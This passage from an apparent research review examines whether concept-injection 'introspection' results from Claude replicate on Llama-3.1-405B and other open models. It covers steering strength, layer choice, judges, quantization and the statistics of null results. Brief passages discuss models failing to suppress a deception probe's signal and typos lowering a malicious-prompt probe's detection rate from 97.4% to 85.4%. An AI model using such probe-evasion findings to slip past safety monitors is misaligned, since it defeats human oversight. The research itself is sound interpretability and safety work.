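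It is also debatable how much of this concerns belief. When no character sees another, asking what Carla thinks is in her own cup has the same answer as asking what is in it, so the model only has to link a person, a container and a drink. The stories with visibility statements are closer to classic false-belief tests, but the interpretation of those experiments is the least settled. Prakash and colleagues warn against interpreting the mechanism as human-like cognition. The replicated finding is most safely read as a claim about how models look up linked items in a prompt. It has no direct bearing on factual recall, where the answer isn't in the prompt and no earlier token holds it as a payload.

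The next test at 405B could take fairly little effort. Prakash and colleagues also tried stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks. All three models could answer when the story had no visibility statement, but none could do so consistently when it had one. The team ran the patching experiments for this version only on Qwen2.5-14B, which again used both lookbacks. Since the 405B model already answers these questions correctly, the final-token experiment could run on it unchanged, with a true middle item for the first time.

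## Reports of injected concepts: two opposite results on Llama-3.1-405B

The concept-injection test was first run on closed models, so the question here is whether a frontier model's result holds in open models that outsiders can examine. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) steered Anthropic's Claude models and asked them whether they detected an injected thought. The best model answered yes and named the right concept about a fifth of the time. Two later studies ran the test on Llama-3.1-405B. One had no successes in 400 trials, and in the other the model reported an injection in up to 31.7% of its coherent answers.

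### The test on Claude

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words. For a word $c$, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, saved the residual stream $a_c$ at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average over a set $B$ of other words:

$$v_c = a_c - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} a_b.$$

This is a difference-in-means direction with a single example on one side. He made some other vectors from pairs of texts. For example, a text in capitals minus a control text gives an "all caps" vector.

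The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the researcher asks "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Steering starts just before this question and continues while the model writes its reply.

The test includes a yes-or-no question because a model that only had to name its current thought could pass without any access to its own state. Steering with a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" a more likely answer to a question about injections.

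Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model writes about oceans and then infers from its own text that someone must have injected "oceans".

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions on about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Other Claude models did worse. Without an injection, the production models reported no detections in 100 trials. Base models, which have had no chat training, often reported injections that had not happened, and none had a success rate above its false-positive rate. Random vectors were much less effective than concept vectors. They had no effect until they were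 as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length the model reported a detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lindsey's data fit three explanations. The ability to report injected concepts could be common to large post-trained models, specific to Anthropic's training, or specific to the most capable Claude models. Experiments on Llama-3.1-405B can test the first.

### No successes in 400 trials

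The null result comes from *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Its author rented eight H100 processors and ran the Instruct version of the model on vLLM, with 8-bit (FP8) weights because full precision cost too much. The author injected two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, two thirds of the way through the model, as in Opus. The test used magnitudes of 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18 and two prompt versions, with 20 trials for each combination of concept, magnitude and prompt version, or 400 trials in total.

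Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the 400 replies by Lindsey's four conditions, and none met all four. The 80 control trials without an injection produced no false positives.

Below a magnitude of about 11 for "all caps", and a somewhat lower one for "love", the model wrote coherent text in which the concept did not appear. Above these thresholds it named the concept but wrote nonsense, in one reply repeating the word "caps" dozens of times. Lindsey had found settings at which Opus named the concept in coherent text, so the author searched for such settings with finer steps around these thresholds, and also at layers 70, 90 and 100. No reply met all four conditions.

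The author had expected a weak effect rather than none. The author's "weakly held" conclusion is that the ability depends on Anthropic's post-training at frontier scale, probably on the assistant character it produces. The author also lists reasons the result might be wrong. The 8-bit weights may distort the residual stream, the injection software may differ from Anthropic's, and "love" and "all caps" may be hard concepts for Llama. The author also did not check whether Llama has the internal features that suppress reports of injection in another open model.

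The 8-bit weights are probably the least of these problems. Llama-3.1-405B kept its massive activations and its lookback mechanism at 8-bit precision, though a subtler effect could be more fragile. Testing only two concepts is a more serious problem. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B and found detection rates from 0% for "monuments" to 97% for "trees". It classed 258 of the concepts as failures, with detection rates below 32%. Two concepts drawn at random from the 500 would both be failures about 27% of the time.

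### 821 concepts on the same model

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used the same prompt and the same kind of vector on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen3-235B. They used 50 concepts from Lindsey and 771 common nouns. On Llama they injected at every tenth layer from 20 to 90, at strengths from 3 to 11. On Qwen they injected at every fifth layer from 20 to 90, at strengths from 3.5 to 6. Claude 3 Haiku judged separately whether each reply was coherent, claimed a detection, and named the right concept.

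| | Lowest rate across layers | Highest rate across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, detection | 4.3% (layer 70) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Llama-3.1-405B, correct name | 0.7% (layer 80) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Qwen3-235B, detection | 3.6% (layer 80) | 53.9% (layer 30) |
| Qwen3-235B, correct name | 1.3% (layer 80) | 13.9% (layer 70) |

Neither model reported a detection without an injection, in 50 control trials for Llama and 30 for Qwen.

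Two choices raise the Llama figures. First, the percentages exclude incoherent replies. If half of the replies at some layer were incoherent, a detection rate of 31.7% there would be about 16% of all replies. Second, Lederman and Mahowald report only strengths 7 to 10 (26,272 trials). They kept a strength only if detection reached at least 25% at the best layer, so the 31.7% describes the settings at which Llama responded most. For Qwen, the paper's priming experiment gives 36.6% as the highest ordinary detection rate, which is hard to reconcile with the 53.9% figure unless the two average over different settings.

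### What makes the model answer "yes"

Steering could make the model answer "yes" more often, whatever the question. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, while steering with the concepts that had worked best. Llama's rate of "yes" stayed at 0.7% or below on 18 of them. The exceptions were whether snakes have eyelids (11.2%) and a question about burning diamonds that the model got wrong even without steering.

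Controls that imitate the wording of the injection prompt gave much less reassuring results. In one, the model reads a transcript about another model and judges whether a researcher injected a thought into that other model. It has no evidence either way, yet at many layers steered models said "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen also answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it had hands it could feel, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections at a higher rate than either of these at the same settings, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the effect is genuine.

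In an earlier version of the paper, they interpreted the third-person control as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its own state, because at some early layers it reported injections into itself far more often than injections into the other model. They later noticed that the third-person prompt was also much longer. When they wrote equally long prompts about Qwen itself, detection at the early layers was also low. A short third-person prompt raised the "yes" rate, though often not to the first-person level. Some of the gap remains, but they say they are less confident in the direct-access interpretation than before.

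Lederman and Mahowald also found that when a model named the wrong concept, its guess had little relation to the correct one. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen answers "apple" to "Name a word" with 97% probability, which partly explains its preference. For Llama that probability is 0.01%, so its preference remains unexplained. Lindsey reports that a Claude Opus 4 variant trained to avoid refusals also named "apple" and "elephant" most often when it reported injections that had not happened.

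Lederman and Mahowald infer that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model responds to the fact of a disturbance without reading what the disturbance is about. Three more experiments support this:

- They replaced the scripted "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread." At layer 40, this raised Llama's rate of correct names from 8.1% to 17.4%, and detection only from 28.7% to 36.5%. The rise in names is unsurprising with the word in the prompt. What matters is that detection moved less.
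- They stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections at layer 50 and later.
- They noted where Qwen's guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, later for later injection layers.

In the last two cases, the correct name seems to come from steering the text as the model writes it.

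### The two designs side by side

| | Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | Lederman and Mahowald, Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 50 | 2 | 821 |
| Layers | Sweep, best about two thirds through | 84 of 126, then 70, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90 in tens, best at 30 |
| Strengths | 2 and 4 worked best | 5 to 18 | 3 to 11, results for 7 to 10 |
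| Success | All four conditions | All four conditions | Detection and naming scored separately |
| Incoherent replies | Failures | Failures | Left out |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Weights | Full precision, according to the null's author | FP8 | Not stated in the methods |
| Result | About 20% | 0 of 400 | Detection 4.3–31.7%, correct name 0.7–12.9% |

The layer alone may explain most of the disagreement. Llama responded least at layers 70 and 80 in Lederman and Mahowald's sweep, and the main test behind the null result was at layer 84. The rate of correct names at layer 80 was 0.7%, which would give about three in 400 trials even if every reply were coherent. Some of those would probably fail the other conditions, so finding none is not surprising.

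The best layer in Llama-3.1-405B was 30 of 126, a relative depth of 0.24, compared with 37 of 62, or 0.60, in Gemma3-27B. Layer 84 was a sensible choice because it matches the best relative depth in Opus, but converting layers by relative depth led to the wrong part of the Llama model. The follow-up sweep went no earlier than layer 70.

Strength is harder to compare, because the post does not say whether its author rescaled the vectors before multiplying them by the magnitude. If the units match Lederman and Mahowald's, only one of the five main magnitudes, 10, lies in the range where Llama both responded and stayed coherent. That leaves 80 informative trials out of 400, plus those from the finer sweep. Some evidence suggests the units match, since Llama's text at late layers broke down almost completely at strength 11 in one study and "all caps" turned to nonsense at about the same magnitude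 in the other.

The scoring also differs. If the injected concept was "blood" and the model replies "Yes, I detect an injected thought about an apple", the reply counts as a detection for Lederman and Mahowald but as a failure under the four conditions. Their figure for correctly named concepts is closer to the score under the four conditions, but it doesn't require the model to claim a detection before naming the concept. They also instructed their judge to accept anything in the same "semantic neighborhood", and they admit that it was sometimes too permissive.

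The two studies have no concepts in common, because neither "love" nor "all caps" is among the 821 nouns. As far as the published numbers show, the studies don't disagree at any setting they both tested. The strict success rate for Llama at layer 30 is unknown, but if the judge made few errors, it is at most 12.9% of coherent replies.

### Why Llama might still differ from Claude

Anthropic's post-training could explain why Opus does better than Llama, but not why two studies of the same Llama model disagree. There is good evidence that some kind of post-training matters. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The base model and the copy made after supervised fine-tuning reported an injection whether or not there had been one. The first copy that could tell the difference was the one made after direct preference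 optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Its false positives fell to about zero, and it still detected some injections.

Macar and colleagues then fine-tuned the supervised copy themselves on 5,000 such pairs. The detection rate minus the false positive rate was +14.4 percentage points with DPO, but −13.5 points when they trained only on the better answers. The pairs did not need to cover any particular subject. This is evidence that methods other than Anthropic's can produce the effect, although Anthropic's may produce more of it. The official DPO version of OLMo detected and correctly named the concept in only 3.5% of trials.

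They also used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe what a feed-forward block computes, to trace how Gemma3-27B reaches its answer. They found two groups of features. "Gate" features, mostly in layers 45 to 61, push the answer towards "No" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carrier" features in earlier layers each respond to a particular kind of injection and reduce the activity of the gates. When the researchers held the 200 strongest gates at their values from runs without an injection, detection of real injections fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

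Refusal also affects detection, though apparently not through the gates. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The paper reporting the null result suggests that the gate may be the refusal direction, and that Anthropic's training may have weakened it. But the main gate behaved the same way after the refusal direction was removed, so the two seem to be separate. The base model, where this gate is weak, reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one. Weaker gates alone would therefore probably give Claude false positives, but Lindsey found none in Opus.

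Llama-3.1-405B shows signs of a suppressed signal. Lederman and Mahowald took replies in which the model denied an injection that had in fact happened, and computed a prediction from each layer, as DoLa does. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection (an appendix gives much larger factors). It dropped in the late layers. The same rise and drop could have happened in the trials that gave the null result, where the author scored only the written replies.

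### Steering as noise

*Introspection or entropy* offers a less generous explanation of the "yes" answers. This is another post on LessWrong, and its author tested 14 open models from five families, including Qwen3-235B. *Introspection or entropy* starts from the difference between the scores of the two possible answers,

$$L = \mathrm{logit}(\text{yes}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{no}),$$

and compares how far an injection moves $L$ on the detection question and on a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?":

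$$S = \Delta L_{\text{detection}} - \Delta L_{\text{factual}}.$$

If the model responds to the injection itself, $S$ should be clearly positive. Its mean over the models was +0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.138 to +0.163). The author proposes that steering pushes $L$ towards zero on any question, so that a firm "no" becomes a hesitant one.

The usual controls would easily miss this effect. Suppose an injection adds 4 to $L$ on every question. If $L$ is −10 for the question about the flat Earth, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, and the model still almost always answers "no". If $L$ is −2 for the detection question, the probability rises from 12% to 88%. Lederman and Mahowald's comparisons of "yes" rates, such as the one with the cow, are open to this objection, because $L$ may start much lower for the cow question than for the detection question.

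However, the average hides large differences between models. $S$ was +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 for one with 32 billion, so a single account may not cover them all. Lederman and Mahowald also found that steering mostly lowered "yes" relative to "no" on factual questions in both of their models, which is the opposite of what a push towards zero would do. Both studies included Qwen3-235B, so the difference must come from the method, perhaps because one study measured the final scores of a forced one-word answer and the other looked at each layer.

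The post's second experiment agrees better with Lederman and Mahowald's results. The author injected one concept and asked about another, for example injecting the vector for "masquerades" and asking whether there was an injected thought about oceans. No model answered "yes" significantly more often when the question matched the injection. Content-agnostic detection predicts this result. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "introspection". Lederman and Mahowald apply it to a model that detects a disturbance without identifying its content, while the post's author requires the model to represent what the disturbance was.

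The post explains the correct names as concept leakage. After the model has written "Yes, I detect an injected thought about", the still-active steering vector makes its own concept the most likely next word. Lederman and Mahowald's experiment with prompt-only steering supports this explanation for names at later layers, but not for detection, which continued after steering ended.

### Smaller open models

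Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ruled out leakage. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier, fixed part of the conversation, then switched the steering off and asked about it. Any effect therefore had to come through the key-value cache, the stored attention data for those earlier tokens. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With an added document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

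They also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. In the best condition, the guesses carried 1.66 bits of information about the right answer, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. The model identified some concepts almost perfectly, such as "programming" at 99.9%, but never identified "cats" or "bread". This is the best evidence against a purely content-agnostic account, because the steering was no longer active and so could not promote the right word. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the information may persist in the cache without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Choosing from a list is also easier than naming a concept unprompted.

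The result for Llama-3.3-70B is the most relevant to the 405B model. The explanatory document made Qwen2.5-72B more accurate but lowered Llama's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A replication on Llama-3.1-405B using the prompt that worked best on a Qwen model could therefore do worse than one with no extra text.

Other small-scale work also separates detecting an injection from naming the concept. In the blog post *Same size, different mind*, bamdad reports that the Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters never named the injected concept. The largest still reported an injection in 47% of the trials that had one, and in none of the others. The version of the 32B model trained for code named the concept in 2.3% of trials, which again hints that post-training matters.

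A comment under *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, describes a test that avoids the yes-or-no question. The researcher injects the concept into one of five sentences and asks the model which one. A tendency to say "yes" can't raise the score, and random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The commenter reports that accuracy rises with model size.

### Holding a concept in mind on request

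Lindsey also tested whether models can change their internal states when asked. He told them to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the residual stream aligned with the vector for that word. Every Claude model he tested, regardless of capability, represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to.

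This result transfers to open models much more easily than the reports of injected concepts do. It appears in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with no clear trend with size. These models range from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, so none is in the 400B class. The effect probably doesn't require self-monitoring, since a 270-million-parameter model shows it. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may simply mark the sentence's tokens as worth attending to. The control is also limited, because Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B could not lower a deception probe's score when instructed to suppress the signal.

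### Rescoring the replies

The first step in resolving the disagreement needs no new runs of the 405B model, because Lederman and Mahowald already have Llama's replies from 26,272 trials. Someone could rescore those replies by Lindsey's four conditions, counting incoherent ones as failures, and report the result for each layer and strength. If several percent of the trials at layer 30 and strengths 7 to 10 met all four conditions, the null result would apply only to late layers. If the rate were close to zero at every layer and strength, Llama would be detecting injections without identifying them, and the difference from Opus would be real.

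A small new run could then test "love" and "all caps" at layers 20 to 40, with the same strengths and both prompt versions from the null result. It should also save the residual stream at the last prompt token, to check whether the middle layers represent a "yes" even when the model's output is a denial.

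## How far a null result can be trusted

A finding can be missing from the research on 400B-class models because the models lack the effect, because an experiment missed it, or because nobody has run the experiment. Most of the missing findings are probably untested. Nobody seems to have looked for a truth direction, a refusal direction or function vectors in Llama-3.1-405B, so the lack of positive reports is no evidence that the model lacks them. The clearest null result at this size comes from a test of injected concepts, where in 400 trials Llama-3.1-405B never met the strict conditions for reporting an injection and naming the concept.

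How much a null should change anyone's mind depends on the test's power $w$, the probability that it would have found the effect if the effect existed. For a test with no false positives, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{null})}{P(\text{present}\mid\text{null})} = \frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{present})}\times\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

A null result from a test with 95% power multiplies the odds that the effect is absent by 20. At 20% power, it multiplies them by only 1.25. If nobody has run the experiment, the odds don't change. Power also depends on the size of the effect, so a null result can show at most that the effect is smaller than some stated size.

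### Zero successes in 400 trials

Suppose that each trial succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ trials then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With no successes in 400 trials, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.75%. Claude Opus succeeded about 20% of the time at its best settings. At that rate, 20 trials would all fail only about 1% of the time, so the null result easily rules out an effect that large at the settings tested.

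Lederman and Mahowald found that the same Llama model named the right concept in 0.7% of its coherent replies at layer 80 and 12.9% at layer 30. The table shows the probability, at each rate, that every trial would fail.

| Trials that count | 95% upper bound | All fail at a true rate of 0.7% | All fail at a true rate of 12.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.75% | 6% | about 1 in $10^{24}$ |
| 80, magnitude 10 only | 3.7% | 57% | 0.002% |
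| 20, one concept, magnitude and prompt version | 13.9% | 87% | 6% |

The middle row counts only magnitude 10, which was probably the one informative setting if the two studies used the same units.

All of these figures assume independent trials, but the 400 trials covered only two concepts, with 200 trials each. In the experiments on Gemma3-27B, detection rates ranged from 0% for some concepts to 97% for others, so repeated trials of one concept tend to give the same result. A standard correction for such clustering is

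$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per concept and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials of the same concept. With $\rho = 0$, the experiment has 400 independent observations, and with $\rho = 1$ it has two. If the success rates of concepts were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, $\rho$ would be one third, the 400 trials would be worth about six, and the bound would be roughly 40%.

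With two observations, the upper bound on the share of concepts that work at all is 78%, because two random concepts would still both fail 5% of the time if 78% of concepts worked. If instead 30% of concepts worked at layer 30 and Llama named each of those in 43% of trials, the average would again be 12.9%, but two random concepts would both be ones that don't work about half of the time (0.7² = 0.49). The two concepts in the null were not chosen at random, since the author took two that had worked on Claude, but nobody knows whether concepts that work on Claude also work on Llama.

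Chance can therefore explain missing a success rate as low as the one at layer 80, or picking two concepts that Llama never reports. It cannot explain 400 failures if "love" and "all caps" work about as well as the average noun does at layer 30. Even if stricter scoring cut the rate from 12.9% to 2%, the probability that all 400 trials fail would be only about 3 in 10,000. If the two concepts do work that well, the failures must come from a difference in design, most obviously the layer.

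The experimenter could have avoided much of the problem by using the same 400 trials to test 50 concepts once each at eight layers, with one suitable strength. At a true rate of 12.9%, the chance that all 50 trials at the best layer would fail is about 0.1%. If half of the replies were incoherent and counted as failures, that chance would be about 4%.

### Layer, strength and position

Steering results often fail to reproduce, even in small models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) replicated Anthropic's work on steering with sparse autoencoder features, using open autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. Basic feature extraction and steering worked, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering magnitude and the context.

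The best layer in one model is hard to guess from another. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained linear probes to separate vulnerable Python functions from their repaired versions in five code-reviewing models. Cross-validation picked layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and layer 7 in DeepSeek-Coder 33B, so the largest of these three models had the earliest best layer. Testing only the middle of the DeepSeek model would have missed its best layer by a wide margin. A sweep over all layers avoids this problem. If each setting needs many generated replies, the sweep can cover every tenth layer first, then take finer steps around the best one.

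Steering strength causes the same problem. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using vectors scaled to length one. They measured the average length of the residual stream vector at the steering layer and recorded the strengths at which the models still finished their answers normally. The last column shows the largest of these strengths divided by that average length.

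| Model | Residual norm | Strengths with almost no failed outputs | Largest, relative to norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to +8 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to +4 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | −40 to +40 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | −200 to +200 | 0.50 |

An experimenter who copied a strength of 8 from Llama to Qwen would push by 3% of the typical vector length and would probably see nothing. Dividing by the norm shrinks the spread in usable strengths from 50-fold to about sixfold. That is still large enough to hide an effect, so a rescaled strength is a good starting point for a sweep but does not replace it.

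A sweep can also skip the useful range. Bhandari and Wade tried to make models reason for longer or shorter. They could lengthen the reasoning gradually but shorten it by only 12 to 30% before the models abruptly stopped producing any text. The 405B null result had a similar break between coherent replies that lacked the concept and nonsense that named it. Testing finer steps near the break, as was done in the 405B test, is the right response, but it cannot help if the layer is wrong.

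Settings where the model has broken down need to be analyzed separately. Bhandari and Wade first estimated how much steering reduced accuracy without excluding these settings, and the estimate mostly measured the breakdown. The estimated drop was 0.53 where at least 30% of nearby outputs failed and 0.08 where fewer than 5% did. They then excluded strengths at which more than 10% of outputs failed. Lederman and Mahowald used a much more permissive rule, keeping a strength if at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer, so some of their percentages could describe a small minority of the replies.

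A null result may also mean that the intervention never reached the tokens that matter. Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token position at each step and first measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy stayed flat at every strength, but this didn't show that steering was harmless, because a multiple-choice answer takes a single pass through the model and the steering had touched only one token. When they steered every position as a positive control, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They then switched to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model solves in writing, so that steering would act on every token it generates.

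Probes have a similar weakness. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a single typo rotated the activation at that token by 43° to 56° in three small models, and that the disturbance mostly faded within about ten tokens. The paper also tested a probe for malicious prompts that read only the last token of the user's message. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, about three typos per message lowered the probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. Appending a short fixed text and reading the activation there reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6, so the information was still in the model a few tokens later. In a more extreme case, Goodfire found that steering DeepSeek-R1 works only after the model's standard opening. Before a team reports that a 400B-class model lacks a direction, it should try several token positions.

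### Concepts and judges

Steering vectors work much better for some concepts than for others. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues built vectors from prompts written in seven ways. All seven moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often in the opposite direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which some behaviours could not be steered at all.

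Part of this variation is predictable before any steering. Braun and colleagues found that a vector works better when the activation differences used to build it point in similar directions. If the differences for "love" pointed in very different directions, a null result for "love" would be weak evidence about injected concepts in general. The injection studies built each vector from one prompt per concept, so a replication would need several prompts per concept to measure how similar the directions are.

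A second check is to use more concepts. If none of 29 randomly chosen concepts works, the share that work is below 10% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 concepts. Each concept also needs enough trials to detect a success, but Lederman and Mahowald's sweep of 821 concepts shows that this is feasible on the 405B model.

Scoring errors can also hide a success. Bhandari and Wade found that their software for reading answers to maths problems had missed correct ones. Because they had kept every output, they could rescore them without new runs, which changed the verdict on 1,644 items. One Llama run had failed a reliability check only because of this mistake.

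A language model used as a judge can be too lenient or too strict. Lederman and Mahowald's lenient judge could count "hamburger" as a correct answer for "food". For a later experiment they searched the replies for the word itself. A judge that is too strict would weaken a null result because it misses true successes. If it recognises only a share $r$ of them, the bound on the true rate becomes roughly $0.75\%/r$, or 1.5% when it misses half. Hand-labelling a sample of replies would give an estimate of $r$ only if the sample includes some successes, perhaps ones that the experimenter writes.

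A model's written answers can also be too coarse a measure. When Wiryadi asked the models whether a function was vulnerable, they wrote the same word for the vulnerable function and its repaired version in 72 to 97% of cases, and were right about both in only 1 to 13%. A linear probe on the same models gave the vulnerable function the higher score in 61 to 67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The signal is modest, but a study that scored only the written answers would have missed it.

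### Components that compensate

An activation can matter to the answer even if changing it has little or no effect, because another part of the model may make up for the change. Suppose two heads both supply "Paris" and either is enough. Removing one head lowers the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 88%, while removing both lowers it to 10%. An experimenter who tests heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

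For example, in the lookback experiments, Prakash and colleagues patched the ordering IDs at the character and object words, but the answer changed only if they also froze the drink tokens. Without this control, the pointer and the address changed together, and the unchanged answer would have looked like evidence that the model doesn't use ordering IDs.

Later layers can also cancel a signal, as Lederman and Mahowald found when Llama-3.1-405B denied real injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe something similar in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which denies the injection in its written replies although its residual stream shows clear signs of detection that weaken in the final layers. Suppression is different from a spare component taking over, but it would produce the same null in the output.

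Compensation by spare components has the weakest evidence of the explanations here, at least for 400B-class models, where nobody seems to have measured it. Llama-3.1-405B has 16,128 heads, so there is plenty of room for duplicates. A reasonable check is to patch the entire residual stream at a token before testing single heads. If that changes the answer but patching any single head does not, the effect is probably spread over several heads, and the experimenter should patch them in groups. Reading the prediction at every layer would reveal any suppression.

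### Reduced precision

Most teams can run Llama-3.1-405B only at 8 bits per weight, so quantization is an obvious possible cause when an experiment on the model fails. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) calls the use of interpretability tools on quantized models "preliminary", and most of the measurements come from small models.

Probes still seem to work well after a model is quantized. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), which tested models on true and false statements from Bürger and colleagues' study, among others, reports that quantized models represent truth internally much as the original models do, even when they give false answers to deceptive prompts. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on three quantized models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were at least 80% accurate on every natural-language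 benchmark, and linear probes did about as well as small neural networks. This is good evidence of a usable linear signal, but measuring how much quantization weakened it would require running the same probes at full precision. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found no drastic change in neuron behaviour at 4 or 8 bits, though the effects varied by model and task.

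For steering, the most direct comparison is by Bhandari and Wade, who built each vector separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits from the same pairs of prompts. The 8-bit vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones. Even at 0.989, an 8-bit vector of the same length keeps 98.9% of the push along the 16-bit direction. The 4-bit vectors were noisier, with cosines from 0.945 to 0.990. The strength needed for the same change in sentiment was 0.74 to 1.12 times that needed in the 16-bit model, with no consistent increase or decrease.

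They also tested whether steering costs more accuracy in a quantized model, using a rule suited to null results. Before collecting data, they chose 3 percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter. They call two conditions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that margin, and the result inconclusive if any of the interval lies outside it. Pooled over three models, the 8-bit difference was −1.0 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +0.7, so it counts as equivalent. The intervals for the individual models were too wide to decide. They had planned to pool models because their power calculation showed that a single model with about 200 test items had almost no chance of establishing equivalence.

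Quantization can still change a model's abilities, even without steering. Bhandari and Wade's Mistral model solved 54.5% of the maths problems at 16 bits, 48.0% at 8 bits and 36.5% at 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed, solving 86.3%, 87.4% and 84.2%. A replication at reduced precision should therefore also report the unsteered model's performance.

The 405B null used a different 8-bit format from these steering tests. Bhandari and Wade quantized only the weights and kept the activations at 16 bits, whereas the null used dynamic FP8, which normally also rounds the activations entering each layer. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) studied harsher rounding of activations in Llama-3.2-3B. Restoring 8-bit activations to 30 retrieval heads raised the score on a retrieval task from 0.419 to 0.443, compared with 0.427 for 30 random heads. Perplexity,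 the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, barely changed (8.84 to 8.81), so it would not have revealed the loss. The result is mildly reassuring for FP8, because 8-bit activations were the repair in that experiment, but it is also a reason not to trust a quantized copy just because it writes fluent text.

Small losses in accuracy from 8-bit quantization are easy to miss. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested whether models can keep similar competing values apart in memory. Quantizing to INT8 raised the odds of an error by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 in two of three models. A paired test, which compared the same items at both precisions, detected the increase, but an unpaired test lacked the power to detect it.

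For patching, the best evidence comes from the 405B model itself. Prakash and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-14B at 32 bits, Llama-3-70B at 16 bits and Llama-3.1-405B in INT8, and found the same lookback mechanism in all three. So a fairly elaborate effect can survive reduced precision at this size. But precision fell as model size rose, so if the 405B experiment had failed, either could have been the cause. Work on massive activations by Oh and colleagues also succeeded on the 405B model at 8 bits.

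Quantization alone is therefore unlikely to explain 400 failures if the true rate was anywhere near 12.9%. It could matter more for an effect as weak as 0.7%. Running Llama-3.1-8B and the 70B model at both precisions on identical prompts would check this with fairly little compute.

### When a positive result is wrong

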